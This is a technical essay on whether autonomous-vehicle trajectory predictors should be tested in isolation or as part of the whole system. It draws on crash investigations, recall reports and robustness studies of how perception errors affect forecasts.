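On 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, a test car belonging to Uber struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night, away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software, with an employee behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, obtained the car's logs. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019)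 contains a reconstruction, with these main steps:

| Seconds before impact | Perception's label for her | Forecast | What the car did about her |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, not in the car's path | Nothing |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | Nothing |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | Nothing |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane | Nothing |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and moving along the next lane | Nothing |
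| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | Nothing |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane | Nothing |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Held back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown |

The perception system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the crash, but it never labelled her a pedestrian. Whenever her label changed, Uber's software discarded her earlier positions, so it had no record that she was moving sideways. It then treated an unknown object as stationary and predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would follow the lane. Either way, it forecast that she would not move in front of the car.

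A correct forecast would have given the car time to stop. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was 74 metres from the point of collision and travelling at 20 metres per second. Uber's software could brake at up to 7 m/s² and increase the braking by no more than 5 m/s² each second. Stopping within those limits takes about 42 metres.

By the time the software recognised the danger, gentle measures were no longer enough. Uber feared that false alarms would make the car brake hard unnecessarily, so in an emergency the software held back braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. If the car still could not avoid the collision within its braking limits after that second, the software slowed it gradually and alerted the operator, rather than braking hard to soften the impact. The operator had been looking down for most of the final six seconds.

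The car had Volvo's own emergency braking, but this switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Both companies considered the two systems incompatible, partly because their radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements with its system switched on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed ideal sensors and a pedestrian who walked in a straight line at a constant speed, so they probably overstate somewhat how well the system would have done.

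The software reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. Uber had designed it to erase the pedestrian's tracking history when her label changed and to delay braking, and had deliberately switched off Volvo's automatic braking. The crash fits Leveson's pattern, in which components work as designed but the system as a whole is unsafe. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks as a contributing one, so blaming the predictor alone would be wrong.

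An isolated test on curated inputs might well have missed the flaw. The tester would have supplied a complete track labelled "pedestrian" throughout, and Uber's software could forecast a crossing away from a crosswalk if the label stayed the same. (A pass is not certain, because the NTSB also found that the design did not consider jaywalkers.) A tester who changed the label halfway through the track would have found the problem within a few runs, without a car or a simulator. But someone would first have had to notice that perception kept relabelling a person with a bicycle and that each change wiped the track, which engineers learn by running perception and the predictor together. No test of the predictor alone could have revealed the one-second delay.

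### A bus in San Francisco and a pickup in Phoenix

On 23 March 2023 a driverless car run by Cruise hit the back of an articulated bus in San Francisco. Cruise described the fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), which it filed with the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

The perception system at first detected both sections of the bus as it pulled out from a stop. As the bus moved into the car's lane, the rear section hid the front one. The bus then slowed down, but the software predicted that the hidden front section would keep moving forward and pull the rear section with it. As a result, the car began to brake too late to avoid the collision.

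Curated inputs would probably have hidden this fault as well, because the corrected track would have described the whole bus at every moment, including its slowing front section. To expose the error, a tester would have needed a two-part vehicle whose front part disappeared and whose rear part braked within the next few seconds. Such a test is easy to write after the crash, but it requires knowing that Cruise's software handled the bus as two connected sections. A tester with a generic benchmark would not have known this detail of the hand-off.

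On 11 December 2023 in Phoenix, a tow truck was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so that the pickup stuck out into the next lane. A Waymo car hit the pickup. The tow truck drove on, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both crashes were at low relative speed and nobody was hurt. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) covers 444 vehicles, and Waymo began updating the software nine days after the crashes.

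Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) attributes the wrong forecast to a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the truck and the pickup. Waymo gave no details of what perception reported, which path the software forecast or how the planner used it. The predictor may plausibly have forecast that the towed pickup would swing into line behind the truck, or travel in the direction it faced. If so, the error could have occurred even if perception made no mistake, and a tester who thought of the scene could have reproduced it in a single forecast using exact positions and headings. The second crash also illustrates why a predictor's blind spots matter more than one driver's, because every car in the fleet had the same one.

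The recall forms are also biased, since manufacturers write them and may find it convenient to describe a fault as a wrong prediction about an unusual vehicle. The logs in the Tempe case came from Uber too, but outside investigators examined them and questioned the system's design.

### Recalls and investigations of 2025 and 2026

Recalls have continued to involve forecasting. On 8 April 2025 an empty Zoox robotaxi collided with a car in Las Vegas. The car had crept out of a driveway towards the robotaxi's lane. According to Carrier Management (2025), an insurance trade publication, the robotaxi predicted that the car would keep moving, slowed down and steered right, but the car stopped.

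When Zoox recalled the software on 270 vehicles, it described the fault as an "inaccurately confident prediction" (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029*, 2025). minFDE misses this kind of fault because, as in the left-turn example, it ignores probabilities. If a predictor gave an accurate path for the stop but only a 3% probability, its minFDE would be close to zero when the car stopped, but its Brier-minFDE would be about 0.94. An isolated test could therefore reveal this fault if it used a score that accounts for probabilities.

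Zoox also concluded from simulation and analysis that the condition arose only above 40 mph, and it reopened its slower routes after two days. The company did not explain whether the forecast changed with speed or whether a slower car had time to recover. If the second is true, the same forecasting error is dangerous on a fast street and harmless on a slow one, and no measure of displacement error would show the difference.

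An earlier Zoox recall, from March 2025, concerned the opposite mistake. According to the chronology Zoox sent to NHTSA, its software "incorrectly anticipated a collision" in San Francisco in April 2024 and braked hard, and a motorcycle hit the car from behind. When NHTSA closed its investigation, it concluded that Zoox's software had contributed to four collisions, three of which caused injuries. Zoox had argued for months that the braking was not a defect, because such situations were rare and the harm was slight. It is unclear from these documents whether the predictor or the planner was at fault. The harm also depended on who was following behind, which a forecast score doesn't measure.

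Regulators mostly judge driving rather than components. In May 2026, after 16 crashes, NHTSA opened an investigation of Avride, which was testing cars in Texas with an operator on board. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) groups the crashes by what the cars did: changing lanes into other vehicles, failing to slow for traffic ahead and striking stationary objects. Avride recalled 223 vehicles in August. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026), the company wrote that its software could make inaccurate sideways manoeuvres "with high confidence", but did not name the predictor or any other part. Its remedy constrained the manoeuvres, for instance by blocking a lane change when the software identified a possible conflict. Such a fix can reduce the risk even if the forecasts don't change.

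Some other recent cases lie outside forecasting. Zoox reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) that a stopped car might lose track of a person lying beside it and start moving, which is a perception fault. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes cars that drove past ramp-closure signs. NTSB had not yet determined the cause of a Waymo car's collision with a student in Santa Monica when it described its investigation. Recalls are therefore a poor basis for estimating what share of crashes the predictor causes. They do show that wrong forecasts have led to collisions, and that the surrounding design often determined how bad the outcome was.

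### How often researchers test the whole system

Security researchers who attack driving software have mostly tested components on their own. For the survey *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge"), Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022) searched the leading security, computer vision, machine learning and robotics venues from 2017 to 2021 and added a few well-known papers from elsewhere. They kept 53 papers on attacks that address how someone could carry them out against a real driving system, and on defences against those attacks.

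The researchers sorted the papers into tables by the component attacked or defended, so a paper that dealt with several components has several entries. There are 63 entries, 54 for attacks and 9 for defences. Of these, 57 include a test of the component, such as how often a detector misses a stop sign, but only 16 include a test of how the vehicle drives. The well-known figure of 74.6% is the share of entries, not papers, that test only the component (47 of 63).

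For comparison, Shen and colleagues cite earlier surveys in which 100% of attack papers on drones and 94% of those on speech and speaker recognition tested the whole system. They are mainly concerned that an attack may succeed against a component without affecting the driving. They cite an estimate that fooling a camera detector 98% of the time may still not disturb the tracking that follows. When they tested stop-sign attacks under 45 combinations of speed, weather and lighting, the results for the component often contradicted those for the car.

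The survey is only indirect evidence about predictors, because more than 86% of the work it covered concerned perception and none of it attacked prediction or planning. The attack on predictors by Zhang, Hu and colleagues, who altered a nearby car's path, appeared in the same year as the survey. The 74.6% figure describes research up to about 2021. Finding out whether the habit has changed would require a new count by the same rules, and even that would not show how many of the untested attacks would have worked.

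As a remedy, Shen and colleagues propose a shared platform called PASS. Researchers would plug an attack or defence into a common driving system, run it through the same scenarios and score it the same way. Using the same scenarios matters because an attack can have different effects on a motorway and a local road, where braking distances differ. The platform would rely mainly on simulation, and use real vehicles to calibrate the simulator and to test the few situations that are easy and safe to stage.

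### What supporters of isolated tests reply

The most obvious objection to testing the whole system is cost. Shen and colleagues themselves put the price of one research vehicle at about $250,000, not counting the test track or engineering time. Deliberately provoking crashes is also dangerous. Simulation costs much less, but researchers still have to modify the simulator for each attack or sensor fault.

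Rare events make the cost worse. Suppose a fault causes a serious crash on average once every 10 million miles. If a fleet drives $n$ miles without such a crash, the number of miles needed to be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than $\lambda$ per mile is:

$$n=\frac{-\ln(0.05)}{\lambda}\approx\frac{3}{\lambda}$$

With $\lambda$ = 1 in 10 million, the required distance is 30 million miles, and a major software update would call the result into question. Waymo had driven a little over 10 million driverless miles by February 2024. Uber's cars had covered the Tempe test route about 50,000 times before the fatal crash. In San Francisco, Cruise's faulty release was in use for ten weeks before the collision with the bus. Ordinary driving finds such faults slowly, whereas a tester who already suspects one can generate thousands of suitable inputs for the predictor in an afternoon.

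Simulation can concentrate on rare events, so the dispute is about how realistic it is. Shen and colleagues rate real vehicles above simulators for realism, but report that, for the attacks they examined, results in a good simulator correlated strongly with results in the physical world. This is useful evidence about attacks on perception, but weaker evidence about how realistically simulated drivers behave. To show the consequences of a forecast, a simulator needs drivers who yield, hesitate or push in much as people do. A collision in a simulator may be the fault of an unrealistic driver.

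Whole-system tests also give little help in locating a fault, which is the main reason for testing predictors in isolation. The NTSB did trace the Tempe forecasts to the discarded history, but it had detailed logs, the company's cooperation and only one crash to study. Shen and colleagues accept the point for their own field, and advise anyone who attacks a predictor to isolate it from the weaknesses of perception, for instance by driving a real car along an unusual but possible path that perception tracks correctly.

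A cautious planner can also hide a weak predictor. If a car leaves large gaps, poor forecasts may never lead to a collision in testing. When engineers later change the planner to make the car less cautious, the predictor's weakness shows up, and they may blame the new planner. Supporters of whole-system tests can rightly answer that the car was safe until the change, but engineers would like to know in advance how much of their safety margin the predictor's errors use up.

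### Deriving the predictor's pass mark from a hazard

Supporters of the middle view keep the component tests but set the pass marks differently. On a benchmark, a predictor does well if its error is lower than its competitors'. Under the middle view, engineers start with something the vehicle must not do, work out what each part must do to prevent it, and test the part against that requirement. They then test the whole vehicle to check their reasoning. Two safety standards follow this general approach.

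ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise although nothing has broken, such as when a working camera cannot see through glare. A separate standard, ISO 26262, covers electronic faults. Under ISO 21448, developers identify hazards for the whole vehicle, then look for the design weaknesses and road conditions that could trigger them. In Tempe, the weakness was the discarded history, and the trigger was a person crossing with a bicycle, whom perception kept relabelling.

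The standard sorts driving scenarios by whether developers know of them and whether they are hazardous. For known hazardous scenarios, developers can test sensing and planning functions separately as well as the integrated system. For unknown hazardous scenarios, they need broader searches, such as long road tests and randomised simulation, and they judge the remaining risk for the whole vehicle. Waymo's towed pickup would have belonged to the unknown group before December 2023. Afterwards, a developer could add it to its component tests and repeat it for each new version of the software with almost no effort.

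The US standards body UL first published UL 4600, a standard for judging the safety of autonomous products, in 2020. It requires a safety case, a written argument with evidence that the vehicle is acceptably safe for its intended use. The standard does not set a required number of test miles or a maximum displacement error. The safety case must cover prediction, among other functions, but developers can use a low ADE as evidence only if they can explain which claim about the vehicle it supports. After release, they must also keep measuring whether the assumptions in their argument hold.

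Neither standard includes a ready-made requirement for a predictor, but engineers could derive one. In the following example, the hazard is that a car travelling at 45 mph hits a pedestrian crossing the road away from a crosswalk.

1. **How early must the car act?** With the braking limits of the Uber car, stopping from 45 mph takes about 42 metres, or 2.1 seconds of driving at that speed. Allow another 0.4 seconds for the software and brakes to respond. The car then has to decide at least 2.5 seconds before it would reach her.
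2. **Why does it need a forecast?** At 1.4 metres per second, the pedestrian is still 3.5 metres from the meeting point at that moment, about one lane's width. If the planner considered only her present position, it would see no reason to brake.
3. **What must the predictor deliver?** Suppose the planner brakes for any future with a probability of at least 10%. The predictor must then give at least 10% to futures in which she enters the car's lane, no later than 2.5 seconds before the car would reach her.
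4. **On what inputs?** The requirement must hold for the tracks that this car's perception really produces, including several changes of label within about a second, as in Tempe.
5. **How often may it fail?** This depends on how often the car meets such pedestrians and on what else protects them.

For the last step, let $e$ be the number of such encounters per hour of driving, $p$ the probability that the predictor fails to meet the requirement, $a$ the share of the resulting collisions that a separate emergency brake prevents, and $r$ the highest acceptable rate of collisions per hour. If every failure would otherwise end in a collision, the developer needs:

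$$e\,p\,(1-a)\le r$$

Suppose there is one encounter per 100 hours and the acceptable rate is one collision per 10 million hours, both invented figures. If $a$ is 0.85, based on the 17 in 20 from Volvo's simulations, then $p$ must be at most about 1 in 15,000. Without the emergency brake, $a$ is zero and $p$ must be at most 1 in 100,000, so the requirement on the same predictor is almost seven times stricter.

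This calculation also explains why supporters of the middle view want to keep isolated tests. Showing a failure rate below 1 in 15,000 takes about 45,000 crossings without a failure, by the formula for rare events. *CausalAgents* used about 43,000 scenes, so a test of that size is practical for a predictor alone. A car that met one such pedestrian every 100 hours would need about 4.5 million hours on the road to record 45,000 crossings.

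The requirement depends on the formula's assumption that the predictor and the emergency brake fail independently, but a dark road could make both fail at once. Leveson also objects to multiplying probabilities this way, because accidents often come from a shared design decision or a mistaken assumption, for which nobody has a probability. In her method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis, analysts identify unsafe control actions, such as failing to brake for a person in the car's path, and then work out what could cause them. Applied to the Tempe crash, this would lead to the non-numerical rule that the software must keep a road user's history when the label changes. Uber made that change after the crash, and a tester can check it on the predictor and its input code in minutes.

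Requirements of either type also need a matching limit on false alarms. A predictor could meet step 3 by forecasting that every pedestrian on the kerb will step out, and the car would then brake unnecessarily and risk being hit from behind, as Zoox's did. The 10% in step 3 is also specific to one planner. If engineers raised its braking threshold to 20% to make the ride smoother, a predictor that gave the crossing pedestrian a 15% chance of stepping out would no longer make the car stop, although its score in the isolated test would be the same.

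## Whether perception errors change which predictors are robust

Engineers who derive a predictor's pass mark from a hazard, as in the pedestrian example, have to check it on the tracks that the car's own perception produces. Most benchmarks supply curated tracks, on which predictors usually do better. Testing on curated tracks misleads engineers who are choosing between predictors only if perception errors change the ranking, as they did for the invented predictors A and B. If perception errors doubled every predictor's forecast error, the best predictor on curated tracks would still be the best choice. Several research groups have published figures that can be used to check whether the ranking of real predictors changes, though most reported mainly how much the forecast errors grew.

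### How perception errors reach the predictor

The simplest error is a misplaced position. Suppose a car is driving at 10 metres per second and perception records its position every 0.1 seconds, so that it moves 1 metre between frames. If the latest position is 0.2 metres too far forward, the car seems to have moved 1.2 metres. A predictor that works out the speed from these two positions gets 12 metres per second instead of 10:

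$$\text{speed error}=\frac{\text{position error}}{\text{time between positions}}=\frac{0.2\ \text{m}}{0.1\ \text{s}}=2\ \text{m/s}$$

If perception places a car 0.2 metres too far forward in the latest frame, and frames are 0.1 seconds apart, a predictor that compares the last two frames overestimates the car's speed by 2 metres per second. A forecast that assumes constant speed is then 6.2 metres too far ahead after three seconds, with 0.2 metres of the error coming from the starting position and 6 metres from the speed. If the predictor compared positions one second apart, the forecast would be only 0.8 metres off. Sideways errors distort the direction of travel. A car moving at 2 metres per second covers 0.2 metres between frames, so a sideways error of 0.2 metres makes it appear to be veering off at 45 degrees.

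Other errors change what the track contains:

- Perception may detect a car late. The predictor then has only one or two past positions and may be unable to tell how fast the car is moving. If perception misses the car in the latest frame, most predictors make no forecast for it at all.
- The tracking software may swap the identities of two cars in neighbouring lanes. Each track then jumps sideways by a lane's width, and the predictor receives a past that partly belongs to another car.
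- Perception may give an object the wrong class, so that the predictor expects a pedestrian to follow a lane, as in Tempe.
- The stored map may be out of date, or the perception software may fail to draw one, and the predictor loses the lanes that most vehicles follow.

An attacker could cause many of these errors by interfering with the sensors, but they also occur in ordinary driving.

### Swapped identities

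In *Motion Prediction Performance Analysis for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Trabelsi, Beveridge and Blanchard (2021) investigated whether a predictor should use tracks at all. They trained three neural networks on the Lyft Prediction Dataset, which contains 1,118 hours of traffic recorded in Palo Alto. Each network received top-down images showing a map and the positions of all road users over the past second, and forecast the next five seconds.

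The track-free network received the earlier positions without information on which road user each belonged to. The track-based network also received an arrow from each past position to the same road user's present position. The hybrid network combined the track-free images with a list of each road user's past movements.

The researchers first used the dataset's own tracks, which they treated as error-free. They then assigned the identities with a real tracker that had won a competition on the nuScenes dataset:

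| Predictor | ADE, error-free tracks (m) | ADE, real tracker (m) | FDE, error-free tracks (m) | FDE, real tracker (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Track-free | 1.379 | 1.379 | 2.577 | 2.577 |
| Track-based | 1.328 | 1.478 | 2.556 | 3.013 |
| Hybrid | 1.345 | 1.485 | 2.552 | 2.987 |

With error-free tracks, the two networks that used tracks led by 0.03 to 0.05 metres in ADE. With the real tracker, they fell behind by about 0.1 metres in ADE and more than 0.4 metres in FDE. An engineer who relied on the error-free test would have chosen the wrong network for this tracker.

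Tracks should help most in crowded scenes, where it is hard to tell whose past is whose, but the tracker is also more likely to swap identities there. Among road users moving faster than 3 metres per second with a neighbour within 4 metres, the track-based network had an ADE of 2.181 metres with the real tracker, compared with 2.056 metres for the track-free network.

The comparison favours the track-free network because the test added wrong identities, which did not change its score, but no missed or misplaced objects, which would have hurt it too.

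Trabelsi and colleagues also swapped identities artificially, raising the chance per track from 0% to 20%. The track-free network did best once the chance exceeded about 0.8%. This figure is not directly comparable with a real tracker's swap rate, because the procedure probably introduced swaps more often than the stated chance, for instance by applying it again at each time step. At a 1% chance, the hybrid network's ADE rose by 0.14 metres on average. If only one forecast in a hundred had contained a swap, each of those forecasts would have had to become about 14 metres worse, which seems too large.

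### Missing roads, late detections and wrong headings

*Robustness Benchmark of Road User Trajectory Prediction Models for Automated Driving* (2023) simulates extreme versions of three kinds of faulty input on the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. The researchers had noticed these faults when running predictors in a real vehicle. They deleted all road data, kept only the latest position of the road user whose path the predictor had to forecast, or turned that road user's last heading by 90 degrees.

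They tested four predictors. One simply assumes constant velocity. Another is an LSTM, a network that reads sequences, and it received only the road user's own past. MotionCNN and MultiPath++ also use the roads and other road users. The table gives the minADE in metres over eight seconds for about 64,000 road users:

| Predictor | Original data | No road data | Only the latest position | Heading wrong by 90° |
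|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 8.83 | 8.83 | 8.83 | 8.83 |
| LSTM | 5.16 | 5.16 | 9.44 | 23.45 |
| MotionCNN | 1.39 | 2.93 | 3.96 | 18.74 |
| MultiPath++ | 1.34 | 2.30 | 2.49 | 20.70 |

In the benchmark, the wrong heading increased MultiPath++'s error by 1,444.8%. The increase is so large because, before passing a scene to any of the three networks, the software moves the road user to the centre and rotates everything so that the road user faces a fixed direction. If the heading is wrong by 90 degrees, the whole scene is rotated wrongly, and the network's input shows a car sliding sideways across its lane, which never occurred in its training data.

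The predictors ranked in the same order without road data, and only the two weakest swapped places when they received just the latest position. When the heading was wrong, constant velocity went from last to first. That reversal depends partly on which input the researchers changed, because constant velocity does not use heading and they left the velocities exact. A speed error of 2 metres per second, as in the earlier calculation, could add up to 8 metres to constant velocity's average error over eight seconds. The researchers chose a 90-degree heading error as an extreme case and did not report how often their vehicle made one.

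They then retrained the networks on the original data plus an altered copy. Engineers would probably do the same before choosing a predictor, so the order after retraining matters more:

| Altered copy in the training data | MotionCNN, original test data (m) | MultiPath++, original test data (m) | MotionCNN, altered test data (m) | MultiPath++, altered test data (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No road data | 1.35 | 1.56 | 1.59 | 1.81 |
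| Only the latest position | 1.34 | 1.28 | 1.75 | 2.40 |
| Heading wrong by 90° | 1.45 | 1.33 | 1.46 | 1.31 |

After training on late detections, MultiPath++ was 0.06 metres better than MotionCNN on the original data but 0.65 metres worse when detections came late. Retraining alone changes a predictor's score somewhat, so the 0.06-metre lead could be chance, but the 0.65-metre deficit is harder to explain that way. In each of the other two rows, the same predictor did better on both kinds of test data.

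Some forecasts improved when the researchers degraded the input. The researchers concluded that the networks may not have learned the true relationships in the data. A simpler explanation for part of the effect may be that almost any change to the input shifts the forecast slightly, and some of these shifts happen to bring it closer to the truth, as in many of the deletion tests by Roelofs and colleagues.

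The forecasts that left the road are better evidence for the researchers' conclusion. With only one past position but complete road data, the networks sometimes forecast that a car would drive off the road, which the road data should have ruled out. In the researchers' example, the network no longer made this mistake after training on late detections. As the researchers point out, the lasting benefit is limited to the kinds of error that the engineers thought to include in training.

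### Forecasts from real trackers

In *Towards Motion Forecasting with Real-World Perception Inputs*, Xu, Chambon and colleagues (2023) replaced the curated inputs of nuScenes with the output of real perception software. They compared two predictors trained on curated tracks. AgentFormer reads the map as an image, and LaPred reads it as lines.

The usual displacement errors ignore objects that perception missed, so Xu and colleagues mainly used a score called forecasting average precision. It counts a success when perception places an object within 2 metres of its true position and the best forecast ends within 4 metres of the truth. Missed and invented objects lower the score. The table shows results for exact tracks and for tracks from two camera-based systems, ViP3D and UniAD, with five futures per road user throughout:

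| Tracks | Predictor | Average precision (higher is better) | Miss rate | minADE (m) | minFDE (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | AgentFormer | 0.388 | 0.315 | 1.851 | 3.875 |
| | LaPred | 0.588 | 0.208 | 1.547 | 3.176 |
| From ViP3D | AgentFormer | 0.056 | 0.353 | 2.416 | 4.404 |
| | LaPred | 0.092 | 0.282 | 2.612 | 4.520 |
| From UniAD | AgentFormer | 0.069 | 0.384 | 2.530 | 4.613 |
| | LaPred | 0.123 | 0.278 | 2.684 | 4.678 |

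On exact tracks, LaPred was better on all four scores. On real tracks, it was still better on average precision and miss rate, but AgentFormer had lower displacement errors. This can happen if LaPred makes fewer bad forecasts but its bad ones are worse. For example, final errors of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 16 metres average 4 metres with one miss in five, while errors of 3, 3, 3, 4.5 and 4.5 metres average 3.6 metres with two misses in five. Which predictor is more robust therefore depends on whether frequent moderate errors or rare large ones harm planning more, which these scores don't measure.

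Much of the fall in average precision comes from perception rather than the predictors. In a further experiment with seven detection and tracking systems, LaPred's average precision fell from 0.757 to between 0.142 and 0.317. Judging by their error counts, the two best trackers missed about half of the labelled objects. A missed object lowers every predictor's score by the same amount, so it doesn't help engineers choose between predictors.

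Among objects that perception found, LaPred's minADE rose 32%, from 1.213 to 1.596 metres, with the tracker that scored best on this metric. The true effect may be larger, because trackers find nearby objects more easily than distant ones, and nearby objects tend to be easier to forecast.

Xu and colleagues concluded that swapped identities matter less than misplaced positions. When they kept the exact positions and let a tracker assign only the identities, LaPred's minADE rose by 12%. ADE rose by a similar 11% for the track-based network of Trabelsi and colleagues, so the two studies agree more than their conclusions suggest. Swaps increase error moderately, which is enough to change the ranking when predictors have similar errors and only some of them use identities.

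A map that perception software draws while driving can make predictions worse than having no map. AgentFormer's minADE was 1.851 metres with the stored map, 2.747 with no map and 3.128 with a map drawn by a system called SimpleBEV. The drawn map was worse than none because AgentFormer had not been trained on the peculiarities of such maps. After retraining on them, its minADE was 1.856 metres, almost as good as with the stored map. Retraining helped LaPred less, reducing its minADE with drawn maps from 2.269 metres to 1.670, compared with 1.237 with the stored map.

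Most of the clear reversals in these studies involve predictors that depend on different inputs, such as identities or headings. Engineers comparing such predictors have the most reason to distrust tests without perception errors.

### Passing on the tracker's uncertainty

Engineers can make a predictor more robust to perception errors without merging it with perception, for example by giving it an estimate of how reliable each tracked position is. Many trackers already compute this estimate with a Kalman filter, but most predictors receive only the most likely position.

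Ivanovic, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Propagating State Uncertainty Through Trajectory Forecasting*, gave Trajectron++ the tracker's uncertainty as an extra input. This alone did not make the forecasts less overconfident, because the usual training score rewards narrow forecasts. The score is the logarithm of the probability density at the true position. For a one-dimensional normal forecast centred exactly on that position, with standard deviation $\sigma$, it is $-\ln(\sigma\sqrt{2\pi})$. This is −0.23 when $\sigma$ is 0.5 metres and 1.38 when $\sigma$ is 0.1 metres, and it keeps rising as $\sigma$ shrinks.

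The researchers therefore added a penalty to the training score. They took the true path, gave it the tracker's uncertainty as its spread, and penalised forecasts according to their Bhattacharyya distance from it. For two normal distributions in one dimension, this distance is:

$$D=\frac{(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2}{4(\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2)}+\frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2}{2\sigma_1\sigma_2}$$

Here $\mu$ is the centre and $\sigma$ the spread of each distribution. The distance is zero if the centres and spreads both match. If the centres match but the forecast's spread is 0.1 metres and the tracker's is 0.5 metres, the distance is 0.48.

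Ivanovic and colleagues compared the original Trajectron++, a version that learned only from the penalty, and a version that combined the two. They used nuScenes vehicles, first with labelled positions that they had passed through a Kalman filter, then with tracks from a real lidar detector and tracker. The final displacement errors in metres were:

| Version | 1 s, labelled | 1 s, real | 2 s, labelled | 2 s, real | 3 s, labelled | 3 s, real |
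|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.46 | 1.02 | 1.20 | 2.15 | 2.34 | 3.66 |
| Penalty only | 0.69 | 1.00 | 1.36 | 1.96 | 2.28 | 3.13 |
| Combined | 0.45 | 0.78 | 1.11 | 1.72 | 2.12 | 3.09 |

The combined version was best in every column, so testing on labelled positions would have led engineers to the right choice. But the order of the other versions changed. For predictions two seconds ahead, the original was 0.16 metres better than the penalty-only version on labelled positions but 0.19 metres worse on real tracks.

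Calibration improved more than accuracy. If a forecast is well calibrated, the region drawn around it should contain the true position 86% of the time. For forecasts three seconds ahead on real tracks, the region contained it about 15% of the time for the original and 55% for the combined version, which was therefore still overconfident. The penalty-only version came close to 86%, but its forecasts tended to drift out of their lanes.

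With this remedy, the predictor can still be tested alone, because a tester can supply an uncertainty with each position. Curated tracks don't include uncertainties, so the tester has to produce them, as Ivanovic and colleagues did with a filter.

### Keeping several possible pasts

A tracker normally matches each current detection to an earlier one and discards the alternatives. Suppose a detected car could match either of two earlier detections, with scores of 0.6 and 0.4. If the tracker chooses the first and is wrong, the predictor cannot correct the mistake. An affinity-based predictor uses the detections and their match scores, called affinities, so it can combine both possible pasts and give more weight to the likelier one.

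In *Trajectory Forecasting from Detection with Uncertainty-Aware Motion Encoding*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2022) built an affinity-based predictor that keeps up to ten candidate matches for each detection. They tested it on nuScenes with tracks from a real lidar detector. An ordinary predictor trained on exact tracks had a final error of 1.49 metres after three seconds. Training it on tracker output instead reduced the error to 1.19 metres. The full affinity-based version reached 1.11 metres, so most of the improvement came from the training data rather than the new design.

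These figures do not show whether the ranking of predictors changes, because the researchers did not also test their versions on exact tracks. Xinshuo Weng, who worked on a similar method, told CVPR Daily that people regard detection and tracking as good enough even though both still make errors.

A predictor that uses affinities also does part of the tracker's work. Zhang, Bai and colleagues, for example, trained the matching and the forecasting together. Testers can still run their predictor without a car, but they have to supply detections instead of finished tracks, and a bad forecast may come from a bad match inside the predictor.

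### Training on simulated errors

Real tracker output is expensive to collect, so some researchers simulate its errors. In *RealTraj*, Fujii, Saito and Hachiuma (2024) generated 2,000 pedestrian scenes with a crowd simulator, removed the identities, and corrupted 30% of the past positions by deleting them or adding random noise. Besides forecasting, their network learned to restore deleted positions, remove the noise and work out which positions belonged to the same person. They then fine-tuned it on a smaller amount of real data.

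The extra tasks improved forecasts on JRDB, a dataset that a robot recorded among pedestrians. A version trained in the simulator only on forecasting had an ADE of 0.42 metres on complete inputs and 0.70 metres when the researchers introduced errors into the past positions. The version trained on all the tasks had ADEs of 0.36 and 0.43 metres.

The order of predictors also changed on ETH-UCY, a standard set of pedestrian recordings. With complete inputs, EqMotion and TUTR both had a minADE of 0.21 metres, and RealTraj had 0.23. With many positions missing, RealTraj had 0.30, EqMotion 0.45 and TUTR 1.18. Part of the difference between EqMotion and TUTR may come from the software that filled in missing positions for the predictors that needed complete tracks.

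All the errors in these robustness tests were artificial, and the tests on JRDB used the same kinds of error as training. They show that the network is robust to the kinds of error it was trained on, but real trackers may make different ones.

Xu and colleagues tested this directly. They retrained LaPred in two ways, either with random shifts to 30% of the past positions or with the output of a real tracker, and measured its minADE on real tracks:

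| Tracker at test time | No retraining (m) | Retrained on random shifts (m) | Retrained on this tracker's output (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VoxelNext, lidar | 1.669 | 1.855 | 1.527 |
| UniAD, cameras | 2.142 | 1.976 | 1.608 |
| MUTR3D, cameras | 1.892 | 1.858 | 1.757 |

Random shifts slightly improved the forecasts with the two camera-based trackers and made them worse with the lidar tracker. Real tracker output improved the forecasts with all three, by 7% to 25%. Xu and colleagues call the gains from real output slight, which is true of average precision, a measure that missed objects strongly affect. The gains in displacement error are comparable to the 20% that Zhang, Bai and colleagues obtained.

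One likely reason why random noise is a poor substitute is that real errors persist from frame to frame. A tracker that smooths its output may place a car 0.2 metres too far left for a whole second. Let $\sigma$ be the typical size of the position error, $\rho$ the correlation between the errors in successive frames and $\Delta t$ the time between frames. The typical speed error is then:

$$\sigma_v=\frac{\sigma\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}}{\Delta t}$$

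With $\sigma$ = 0.2 metres and frames 0.1 seconds apart, independent errors ($\rho$ = 0) give a typical speed error of 2.8 metres per second. If successive errors have a correlation of 0.95, the typical speed error is 0.6 metres per second. A predictor trained on independent noise learns to discount sudden changes of speed. This helps little against a steady offset and may make the predictor slower to respond to real braking. This explanation fits the results for the lidar tracker, but none of these studies tested it.

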